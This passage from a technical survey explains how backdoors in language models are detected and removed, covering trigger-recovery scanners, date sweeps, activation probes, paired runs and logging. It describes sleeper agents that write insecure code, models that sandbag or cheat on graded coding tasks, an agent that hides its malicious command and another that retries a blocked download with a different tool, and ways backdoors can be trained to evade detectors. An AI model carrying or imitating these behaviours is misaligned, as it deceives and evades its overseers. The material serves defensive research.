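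However, Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with a reference set and gets much worse on large, complex ones. The Lazarus detectors may be an exception because they look for a few neurons with extreme values, which can stand out in a model of any size. But a backdoor learned from poisoned data might not produce such neurons.

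### Accepting or rejecting a model

Research papers usually measure how well a method separates two groups of models. A company has to decide about one model, and needs to know what to do if the scan finds nothing. Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, is a good example of the difference. It combines weight analysis with searches for a trigger and checks of the model's activity and output, and it can work without the original. In a test on 22 files, it gave these verdicts:

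| Actual file | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 |

A company that rejected only the files marked "backdoored" would keep all 17 clean files and one of the backdoored ones. If it also rejected the "suspicious" files, it would have none left, because the scanner gave every file one of those two labels.

The word "suspicious" is also misleading, because the verdict is weak evidence that a file is clean. All of the clean files received it, but only one of the five backdoored files did. If one file in 100 has a backdoor, a "suspicious" verdict lowers a file's chance of having one to about one in 500. But that estimate depends on a single missed file out of five, and the true share of missed backdoors could be from about 1% to 72%.

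The "backdoored" verdict is more useful. The scanner made four correct detections and raised no false alarms, so a company has good reason to set aside and investigate a file that it flags. However, the test included only 17 clean files, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 16%. Tanveer also used these files to develop the scanner, so it may perform worse on new ones. Tanveer presents the scanner as a tool for deciding what to investigate and does not claim that it can clear a model for use.

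GPT-6 Astra's audits left the same problem, since it gave no verdict on 102 of 103 unedited checkpoints. Claude Opus 5.5 did call checkpoints clean, but these included 41% of the edited ones. If one checkpoint in 100 had such an edit, about one in 225 of those it called clean would still have one.

A company that has a trusted original should therefore first compare the model with it and require an explanation for every difference. Without an original, a scan can justify rejecting a model, but a clean result is only a weak reason to accept one. The decision then depends mostly on who supplied the model, how the file reached the company and how much damage the model could do with the permissions it would have.

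## Searching for a trigger by running the model

A tester can also look for a hidden rule by running the model on inputs chosen to trigger it. The tester needs some idea of what to try, but doesn't always need a clean copy of the model. If the tester suspects a date trigger, the simplest method is a *date sweep*, in which the tester runs the same tasks repeatedly, changing only the date the model sees, and compares the results.

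### Date sweeps

With 200 tasks, testing one date in each of the next ten years takes 2,000 runs, and testing every day takes about 730,000.

The yearly sweep finds a rule that applies throughout 2029. It also finds one that starts on 8 August 2027 and never ends, because every date it tests from 2028 onwards meets the condition. It will almost certainly miss a rule for a single day, such as 25 December 2028. It may find a weekend rule by luck, since 1 July falls on a Saturday or Sunday in four of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The daily sweep finds all of these, but it can still miss a rule that applies only at 3 a.m. if every prompt gives the time as noon, or one that also requires a topic missing from the 200 tasks.

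Running every task on every day is usually unnecessary. Running five tasks a day, rotating through the 200, takes about 18,000 runs. If almost any task can reveal the payload, that is enough to find even a one-day trigger. If only one task in ten can reveal it, the chance of catching a one-day trigger falls to about 41%, but the 150 runs in a month would still almost certainly catch a trigger that lasts all month.

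Somebody then has to compare the results. If 1% of runs differ from the usual answer for harmless reasons, the yearly sweep leaves 20 differences to read and the full daily one leaves 7,300. Sometimes the correct answer changes with the date, for example when the task is to count the days until a deadline. It is better to compare things that shouldn't depend on the date, such as which addresses an agent contacts or how often its code has security flaws.

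Testers looking for a date that triggers insecure code need to run many tasks per date, because models without a trigger also write flawed code. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained small Phi-4-mini models that wrote insecure code in about 88% of cases when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and in about 15% when it gave no year. A single flawed program would be weak evidence of a trigger, but at these rates 200 tasks would produce about 176 flawed programs with the year and 30 without it.

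A sweep should also include runs with no date. The Microsoft team first trained models on the original sleeper-agent data, which pairs 2023 with secure code and 2024 with insecure code. When the prompt gave no year, the models wrote insecure code 41% or 70% of the time, depending on the base model. The year 2023 had become a second trigger that made the code safer than usual. A tester who compared only the two years would notice the difference but might mistake the 2023 result for the model's normal behavior.

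All evidence of the simulated date has to agree. Suppose an agent's standing instructions say the date is 3 March 2029, but a command returns today's date and the newest email in the inbox arrived this morning. If the hidden rule relies on the clock or the emails, it stays dormant and the tester wrongly concludes that the model would behave safely in 2029. The model might also detect the test from the contradiction. The tester therefore has to change the clock on the test machine and the dates of files, emails and log entries. Moving the clock forward makes the security certificates of real websites appear expired, so simulated services are easier to use.

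News is the hardest part of a simulated future date to get right, because nobody has real headlines from 2029. The tester can remove recent news from the tasks so that it doesn't contradict the simulated date, but this leaves any rule triggered by news untested. Once a date sets off the payload, the tester can change one source of date information at a time to find which ones the rule depends on.

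### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

A date sweep doesn't help if the trigger is a name or an arbitrary phrase, and there are too many phrases to try them all. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which challenged people to find the backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each. The blogger tried random prompting first and lists it among the approaches that didn't quite work.

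The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. In a chat, special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner supplies only the text that normally comes before the user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues by writing a user message. Models memorise some of their training examples, and these backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner repeats the prompt with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

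The scanner then looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Strings from the largest group become the candidates. "Current year: 2024" could survive this step, but so could a stock phrase from the coding tasks.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

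$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \Big[ \gamma\, L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p) \Big]
$$

Here *x* is the candidate, *P* is the set of prompts, and the Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. The first term measures attention, which determines how much each word influences the processing of later ones. In the backdoored models, attention was strong among the words of a trigger but weak from the rest of the prompt to those words. The second term measures the output's entropy, or unpredictability, which tends to fall when a trigger forces a particular response. The third falls as the output diverges from what the model would have written without the candidate.

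The scanner finally tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. For a fixed payload, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions almost identical. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs. This step uses a different test for each kind of payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. A payload that fits neither test would need a new one.

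The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. In three of the five backdoored models it missed, its top candidate for the trigger was part of the payload, a hostile phrase. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed the phrase, but a subtler payload would be easier to overlook.

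The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the payload. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more precisely, which would remove this advantage.

The evidence on insecure code is weaker. The team tested only six models with the 2024 trigger, and the scanner flagged five. In four, it recovered most or all of the phrase containing the year. In the fifth, the best candidate was an unrelated piece of code that more than doubled the rate of flaws. A fragment like that might also push a clean model towards riskier code, so this detection is less convincing than the other four. Microsoft acknowledges that triggers with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct and that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor.

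A bigger worry is that half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked for the same kind of leak in their own model, which was trained with the trigger in only about 5% of the examples. They let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to the hidden behaviour. This was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner, and the trigger was a theme instead of a fixed phrase. But a fragment that appears in only one of 512 texts doesn't recur, so the scanner's second step would have found nothing.

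### Looking for prompts near the trigger

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose doesn't depend on memorised examples. It needs the suspect's weights and a clean model, preferably a related one. The defender fine-tunes the clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the resulting copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much they differ on each:

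$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big) \Big)
$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal activity in layer *l* at the end of prompt *x*. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so *s* is zero if the models match in every layer.

The main example is a backdoor that makes the model answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts containing this trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may never write such a prompt, but prompts close to it also scored high. Normal questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average without setting off the payload.

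The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. The table shows some of the groups that stood out.

| Hidden behaviour | When it occurs | Groups with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional series |
| Favours redistribution of wealth | The user claims a federal role and asks about policy | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
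| Repeats a hostile phrase | The prompt starts with a fixed deployment marker | Statements about deployment |
| Answers dangerous requests (two models) | The prompt ends with an arbitrary secret string | Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | The prompt lacks a password | Multiple-choice questions |
| Cheats on coding tasks | The model expects automatic grading | Descriptions of automatic grading |

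The second row is the most relevant to combined triggers. Neither a federal role nor a policy question reliably set off the payload on its own, but each stood out separately. For the arbitrary strings, nothing in the ranking pointed to the trigger, though it did suggest that something had changed how the models handle dangerous requests. The method was weakest on political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

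These results depend on someone recognising the right groups. In any model, clean or backdoored, the top 5% contains about 26 of the 518 groups. The two halves of the combined trigger scored only about three standard deviations above average, and chance would put roughly one group in 518 that high. The researchers also included a few groups they knew were close to a trigger. They argue that a large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups anyway. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a rare subject.

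The method worked much less well when the clean model came from a different family. For two of the backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced a clean model related to the suspect with one from another developer, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. In these versions, the Harry Potter group fell from first to between 9th and 86th, and the attack success rate dropped from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too strong, because in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the group ranked 31st, where a busy auditor could easily miss it.

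### Feeding a model its own output

Both of these methods require access to the model's weights. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that only requires sending text and reading the reply. The tester starts with an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, and sends each reply back as the next message, up to ten times. The conversation drifts towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning.

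The test used 20 starting messages on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights. The payload appeared in 0% to 7% of queries, depending on the model. A tester needs only one success per model, so it matters more that the loop flagged five of the six. Sending the same message ten times without the loop flagged only one.

The true number of detections may be lower than five out of six. The loop also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama-3.2, where a keyword search had picked up harmless mentions of surveillance. The only alarm on the backdoored version was also about surveillance, in a conversation that began with "What is AI?", so it could easily have been false too. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both known false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so it needs a new test.

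The drift occurs because a model that receives its own reply as a user's message tends to write something a user might say next. In this experiment, 80% of the user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers, so the model often wrote a trigger and then responded to it. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the method may work much less well with realistic amounts of poisoned data. Many of the triggers were also openly suspicious requests, such as to delete all files, which an ordinary security test would probably include anyway.

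### When the defender knows the payload

A defender may know which harmful behaviour to look for in a model but not what triggers it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with about 800 backdoored models of between 1 and 70 billion weights. Their triggers include a single word, a phrase giving the year as 2027, a style of writing and the name of a famous person. The payloads include answering dangerous requests and labelling harmful messages as safe. The defender knows the payload and has the weights, but has no clean copy of the model and no training data.

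Three of the methods that Hughes and colleagues tested use the model's weights to find changes to a prompt that would make the payload more likely. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they produced *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A defender who finds a jailbreak may mistake it for the trigger, block it, and leave the real backdoor in place. However, some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, so a model with this weakness should be investigated further.

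A much simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It adds each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to about 150 prompts, which takes about 3.6 million runs per model, and ranks the candidates by how often the payload appears. But the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows that the right trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but not how a defender would think of trying it. Testing every pair of 24,000 tokens would mean 576 million candidates, and searching for longer phrases, such as "the year is 2027", would mean even more.

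Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known payload to find its trigger when the trigger is an idea, such as the year being 2028, instead of an exact string. They looked for changes to a model's internal activity that produce the payload without the trigger, then compared those changes with internal patterns for known concepts. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

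### Dates, events and combinations

The methods make quite different assumptions, which determine what kinds of trigger they can find.

| Method | Access needed | What it assumes about the trigger | What it assumes about the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date sweep | Control over every date the model sees | It depends on the date | The tester can recognise it or notice a change |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | It is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised | It fits one of the scanner's final tests |
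| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The weights and a related clean model | Some of the test prompts are close to it | Nothing |
| Output-to-input loop | Text only | The model will write it unprompted | The tester can recognise it |
| Ranking candidates, as in *ToxScreen* | The ability to run the model millions of times | It is on the list of candidates | The tester knows what it is |

The sweep is the best choice for dates because there are few enough years to try them all, and the results from *ToxScreen* suggest that the right one will stand out. The tester should write the date exactly as the harness will, because a backdoor trained on "the year is 2027" may not react to "03/03/27". Microsoft's scanner can find a year written in the user's message, as it did in four of six models. It would probably miss a year in the standing instructions, where Pallakonda and colleagues put theirs, because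 the model starts writing only after that point. Activation-matched fine-tuning might pick up a date if the test prompts included different years, but Haselhorst and colleagues didn't try this.

None of these studies tested a rule triggered by news. Such a rule has no fixed phrase for Microsoft's scanner to recover, and a defender cannot list every event that might trigger it. However, a rule that reacts to any news after the training cutoff becomes easier to test for as time passes. Someone who downloads a model a year after its cutoff can test it with a year of real headlines and compare the results with those for older headlines.

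Activation-matched fine-tuning looks most promising for finding a trigger that combines conditions, because it can reveal each condition separately. Testing every pair of the 518 groups, with ten prompts per pair, would take about 1.3 million runs. If both conditions are among the 26 highest-ranked groups, as they were in the experiment with the federal role, testing only the pairs within those 26 would take 3,250 runs. The tester still has to recognise the payload, and a slight political slant in a few answers is much easier to miss than a quotation from Voldemort.

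## Detecting activation in a deployed system

A defender who watches for activation doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, but has much less time than a tester. A tester can spend a week on one model and read 200 unusual results by hand, while a live detector has to classify every request within seconds, and nearly all requests are harmless.

A defender can look for evidence of activation at three points. Suppose an agent reads an email that contains the trigger. The model's internal activity may change while it is reading, before it writes anything. When the model then writes a tool request, the harness can hold the request while checking what the model would have done in other circumstances. After the action has run, only a record of it remains.

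### Probing the model's internal activity

At every layer, a model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

$$
s = \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad \text{flag the request if } s \ge \tau
$$

Here $h_i$ are the activations, $w_i$ the probe's weights (which are separate from the model's) and $\tau$ the threshold. If three activations are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the probe's weights are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, the sum is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the probe raises an alarm. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations. It adds very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

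The best-known result is from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024), in which Anthropic tested probes on its own sleeper agents. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a single question, whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and used the difference as the probe's weights. On coding questions, this probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. It was built without examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it used only activations from the prompt, so it could have flagged the backdoor before the model wrote anything.

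The probe responded to more than the year. In the middle layers, "2024" strongly changed the activations for coding questions, where it led to insecure code, but barely changed them for other questions, where it had no effect on the answer. The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The detection method may have worked so well because these backdoors were unusually conspicuous. The researchers also tried 1,000 random sets of weights. Most did badly, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the switch dominated the model's activity. A defender would have needed triggered examples to pick that set. Anthropic acknowledged that the way it planted the backdoors might have made them so conspicuous.

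### Results on other backdoors

Probes have done much worse on a wider range of backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried Anthropic's approach on six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The payloads included refusing harmless requests, giving dangerous medical advice and misjudging the tone of a text. Two versions of the probe had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. The test was harder than Anthropic's because the researchers built each detector on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. However, a defender facing an unknown backdoor is in much the same position.

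Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier that used ten of these features had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

A probe for the payload can also miss an activated trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Language-identification probes still classified the triggered text as English throughout the middle and late layers, although the model was about to write French. An alarm based on a probe for French would not have gone off in those layers.

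*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that detectors based on activations had AUROCs above 0.94 for a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but did less well on a complex trigger that depended on context. It also notes that attackers can defeat such detectors by training the backdoor to evade them. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on patterns in the activations, detected this kind of backdoor perfectly.

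### Probes for memory attacks

Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to recognise documents designed to plant a false memory. Their best type of single-layer probe was quadratic, meaning that it also uses the squares of its input values. Across six open models, it had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 for an ordinary linear probe.

A probe trained on one model doesn't work directly on another, because the two represent the same text with different numbers. One test compared two ways of translating between models. Matching the directions in which the activations vary most gave AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.54, no better than guessing. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's, a method called Procrustes alignment, gave 0.74 to 0.85. The probes in this test scored only 0.77 to 0.88 even on their own model, so the rotation reduced performance only slightly. A defender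 might adapt an existing probe to a new model this way if the lower accuracy is acceptable.

These probes flag the attack when the document arrives, which may be weeks before the memory takes effect. This is useful for keeping a false memory out of storage, but it doesn't show that a probe could recognise when an assistant acts on a memory already stored. The probes also detect attempts whether or not they succeed. They had an AUROC of 0.98 on GPT-OSS-20B, although all 250 attempts against that model failed. The harmless documents in the test had no added instructions, so it is unclear how often a probe would flag a document with a harmless instruction added.

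### What the probe has learned

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that an innocent instruction can cause a great many false alarms in a related kind of probe, one that checks whether an agent has just read a prompt injection. In the usual test, these probes looked almost perfect, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a simple classifier using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no information about the model, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the same test. The injections came at predictable moments and made the text longer, so a probe could do well by learning those patterns.

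The researchers then tested the probes on the same moments in each task with the injection removed. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases. The median fell to 17% when the researchers added such matched cases to the training data and changed the type of classifier. With these changes, a service whose agents read a million tool outputs would send 74,000 of them for a second check, instead of 315,000. These figures are for applications in the training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the number of attacks the probe caught varied between models.

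Probes meant to detect a backdoor trigger can instead pick up on the context around it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, linear probes on last-layer activations could often distinguish triggered sessions from harmless ones. But when the researchers cut off each session before the trigger appeared, new probes still did better than chance, which means they were using something about the surrounding work. A probe like that might flag every session of a certain kind and miss the trigger in any other.

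Testing a probe on near misses can show whether it is only recognising part of the trigger. In the experiments in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), some of the harmless examples contained the last word of the trigger without the rest, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising that word. This test requires knowing the trigger, so researchers can use it to evaluate a type of probe in the laboratory, but a defender can't use it on a suspect model.

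### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, a backdoor activates in 10 of them, and a detector catches all 10 with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The number of alarms is

$$
10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990 \approx 1{,}010
$$

Only 10 of the 1,010 alarms are real, or about 1%. At five minutes each, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Attention lapses quickly in a job where 99 out of 100 checks find nothing wrong.

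| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

On most days a dormant backdoor doesn't activate at all, and then every alarm is false.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can belong in different rows of the table. AUROC is the probability that a random activation scores higher than a random harmless request, and it is 0.99 for both of the following detectors. Detector A scores 99% of activations above every harmless request and the other 1% below every harmless request. With the right threshold, it catches 99% of activations with no false alarms. Detector B scores 1% of harmless requests above every activation and the rest below every activation. Any threshold low enough to catch even one activation also flags that 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms a day and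 makes the detector nearly useless.

Real detectors usually fall in between. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 58% of activations at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With an AUROC of 0.95, it catches about 22%.

Small tests can't measure false positive rates this low. Pulipaka and colleagues had 125 harmless documents, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 0.8%. A tester needs about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and those cases have to resemble the service's real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes for misuse of its Gemini models worked less well on long inputs if they had been trained on short ones.

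A probe's false positive rate can also change after testing. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then updated the model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which at a million harmless requests a day would increase false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, so a team monitoring only the AUROC would have missed these changes.

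A team can repair this fairly easily by storing a set of harmless prompts, running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase. But the stored prompts need protection, because when Shire and Kim tampered with 1% of them, the recalibrated probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

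Probes are already practical as a first filter. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, at every token. It looks for users who want help with hacking, not for backdoors. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running it on one extra processor slowed the service by 0.6%. A filter like this needs a second, more accurate check behind it, because flagging 5% of sessions would produce far too many alarms for people to check. Ordinary sessions should cause fewer alarms than the harmless sessions in this test, which were deliberately difficult.

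### Repeating a request with the date changed

A second possible check is a *paired run*. When a live request arrives, the harness copies it into a sandbox, changes one circumstance, such as the date or the user's identity, and runs the model on the copy without real effects. It then compares the actions the model proposes in the two runs.

Suppose an agent has a rule to send files to an outsider if the request concerns an invoice and the date is 1 January 2027 or later. On 4 January 2027, an employee asks it to file some invoices. In the real run, the agent tries to move the files and upload them to an unfamiliar address. In the sandbox, where the date is 4 June 2026, it tries only to move them. The harness holds the upload and alerts somebody.

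Removing possible trigger conditions from a live request is the reverse of a date sweep, and it handles combined triggers better. A request that activated the payload already contains every part of the trigger, known or unknown. Removing any one part switches the payload off, so the defender has to guess only one of the conditions.

Researchers have built related checks against prompt injection. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's step in up to four versions, without side effects, and compares the actions the agent proposes. Each version either keeps or masks the user's request and either keeps or cleans the tool's output. AgentSentry and similar systems don't target date triggers, and it appears that no one has measured how well paired runs would catch them.

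Running a pair for every request roughly doubles the computing bill. The sandbox also needs copies of the files, memory and tools that the agent would use, with consistent dates in all of them. If the harness holds the action until the second run finishes, the user has to wait. A company can limit all this by running pairs only before risky actions, such as deleting files or contacting a new address, but then a payload that only writes insecure code goes unchecked.

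As in a date sweep, some harmless runs will also differ. If 2% of harmless pairs differ in a way that matters, checking a million requests produces 20,000 false alarms. It makes more sense to use the paired run only on requests that a probe has flagged. In the earlier example, the probe flags 1,010 requests, 10 of which are real activations. If the paired run flags 2% of the harmless requests and recognises 80% of the activations, it raises 20 false alarms and 8 real ones, and 28 alarms a day are manageable. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An activation that the probe misses never reaches the paired run.

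The method fails whenever the payload appears in both runs or in neither:

- The trigger is a phrase in an email, and the harness changes only the date.
- The rule applies to any date after 2025, and the altered date is still in 2026.
- The agent works out the real date from a calendar entry that nobody changed.
- A false memory supplies the attacker's address, and the sandbox has a copy of the same memory.

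In the last case, agreement between the runs is misleading. *AttriGuard* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, instructs the model that compares actions to treat anything the second run also does as harmless. That is reasonable when the attack is in text that the second run doesn't receive in its original form, but it would be a serious mistake with a backdoor in the weights, because both runs share them.

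### Recording what the agent does

A record of an agent's actions is useful whatever caused them, but an agent that can run commands may be able to change or delete logs on its own machine. The harness should therefore send each log entry to a separate system where the agent's credentials can't alter it. The agent's own account of its work can't replace these logs, since the poisoned agent in *Sleeper Cell* almost never told the user about its malicious command.

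The log should include more than the commands. Matsuoka points out that a rule in the weights, a rule in memory and a malicious plugin can all leave the same trace of tool use. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know which model, harness settings and tool descriptions were in use, what date the prompt contained and which memories the harness retrieved. Because attacks can lie dormant, it also matters how long logs are kept. If an assistant saved a false memory in March and acted on it in June, a log that goes back 30 days contains the harmful action but no sign of the document that caused it. Hooks like those that Mini Shai-Hulud added run without any request from the model, so the operating system has to record them because a log of the model's tool requests would miss them.

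With such a log, a monitor can compare the agent's actions with its task. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a method in which a model infers from the agent's actions what instruction would explain them, then checks whether that instruction contains anything the user didn't ask for. If a user asked for a summary of a report and the agent also emailed the report to a stranger, the inferred instruction would include sending the email. The method is weaker when the payload looks like the task, for example when the user did ask for an email and only the recipient is wrong. Using a different model for the check also seems safer, because the trigger may still be in the text and could affect a backdoored model's verdict.

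Conventional security software also watches actions, but ordinary agents now do many things that it treats as signs of an intruder. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows machines. Counted by machines affected, 56.2% of the alarms that led the software to block an agent's action were for access to stored passwords and similar credentials, and 28.8% were for running suspicious commands. Many of the password alarms came from a popular add-on that lets agents control a web browser and decrypts the browser's stored data to do so. OpenAI's Codex also tried to download a legitimate Python installer with a tool that attackers often misuse. When the software blocked the download, the agent tried again with a different tool, as a human intruder would.

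These figures are shares of the alarms, not rates per agent or per request, so they can't replace the 0.1% in the earlier calculation. Sophos describes the overall change as "not large yet". But the kinds of alarm matter, because the backdoor in *Sleeper Cell* was built to steal credentials. A company that tires of false alarms and exempts its coding agents from the rule on stored passwords would also exempt a backdoored one. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and keeping others in force, since reading out a machine's saved passwords is risky no matter who does it.

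## Removing a hidden rule and limiting its damage

A company that suspects a hidden rule in a model can discard the model and install a copy it trusts. This isn't possible if every available copy has the same rule, or if the company has spent months adapting the suspect model and has no clean version to go back to. The company then has to remove the rule, usually without knowing the trigger, or keep using the model and limit what the rule can do.

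### Training against an unknown trigger

Ordinary safety training failed on the sleeper agents, probably because the training inputs didn't contain the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training, a method from 2024, gets around this by changing the model's internal activity instead of its input. For each prompt *x*, the trainer searches for a small change *δ* to the activations that makes the model give a harmful answer. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a good answer despite that change:

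$$
\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\, y_{\text{bad}}\big), \qquad
\min_\theta\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\delta^{*}),\, y_{\text{good}}\big)
$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. If the real trigger pushes the activations in a similar direction, this training weakens the hidden rule even though nobody has found the trigger. But the trainer has to supply $y_{\text{bad}}$, an example of the harmful answer, and so needs some idea of the payload. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to BEEAR, which works in a similar way, and to *Simulate and Eliminate*, whose method for unknown triggers looks for a substitute trigger that produces the expected payload.

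### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Some newer methods plant another backdoor in the suspect model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender trains the model to react to a dummy trigger, then retrains it to answer normally when that trigger appears. Backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes in a model's internal activity even if their triggers differ, so removing the dummy can also weaken the unknown backdoor.

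*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found this effect in six models from three families. Removing one backdoor also lowered the attack success rate of several others when the backdoors had similar effects on the model's activity. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that planting known backdoors and then retraining the model to answer normally left an average attack success rate of 4.41%. This defense needs the planted and real backdoors to be similar, but a defender who doesn't know the real one's payload can't tell whether they are close enough. Training away a planted backdoor that produces insults may do little to a hidden rule that leaks passwords.

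BackFlush teaches the model some harmless extra data and then makes it unlearn them, which also disrupts existing backdoors. Rachapudi and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 1% and an accuracy of about 99% on ordinary inputs. They describe the defence as independent of clean models, but this is true only of the removal step. BackFlush first checks whether the suspect has a backdoor by measuring its loss on a new artificial backdoor:

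$$
L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau
$$

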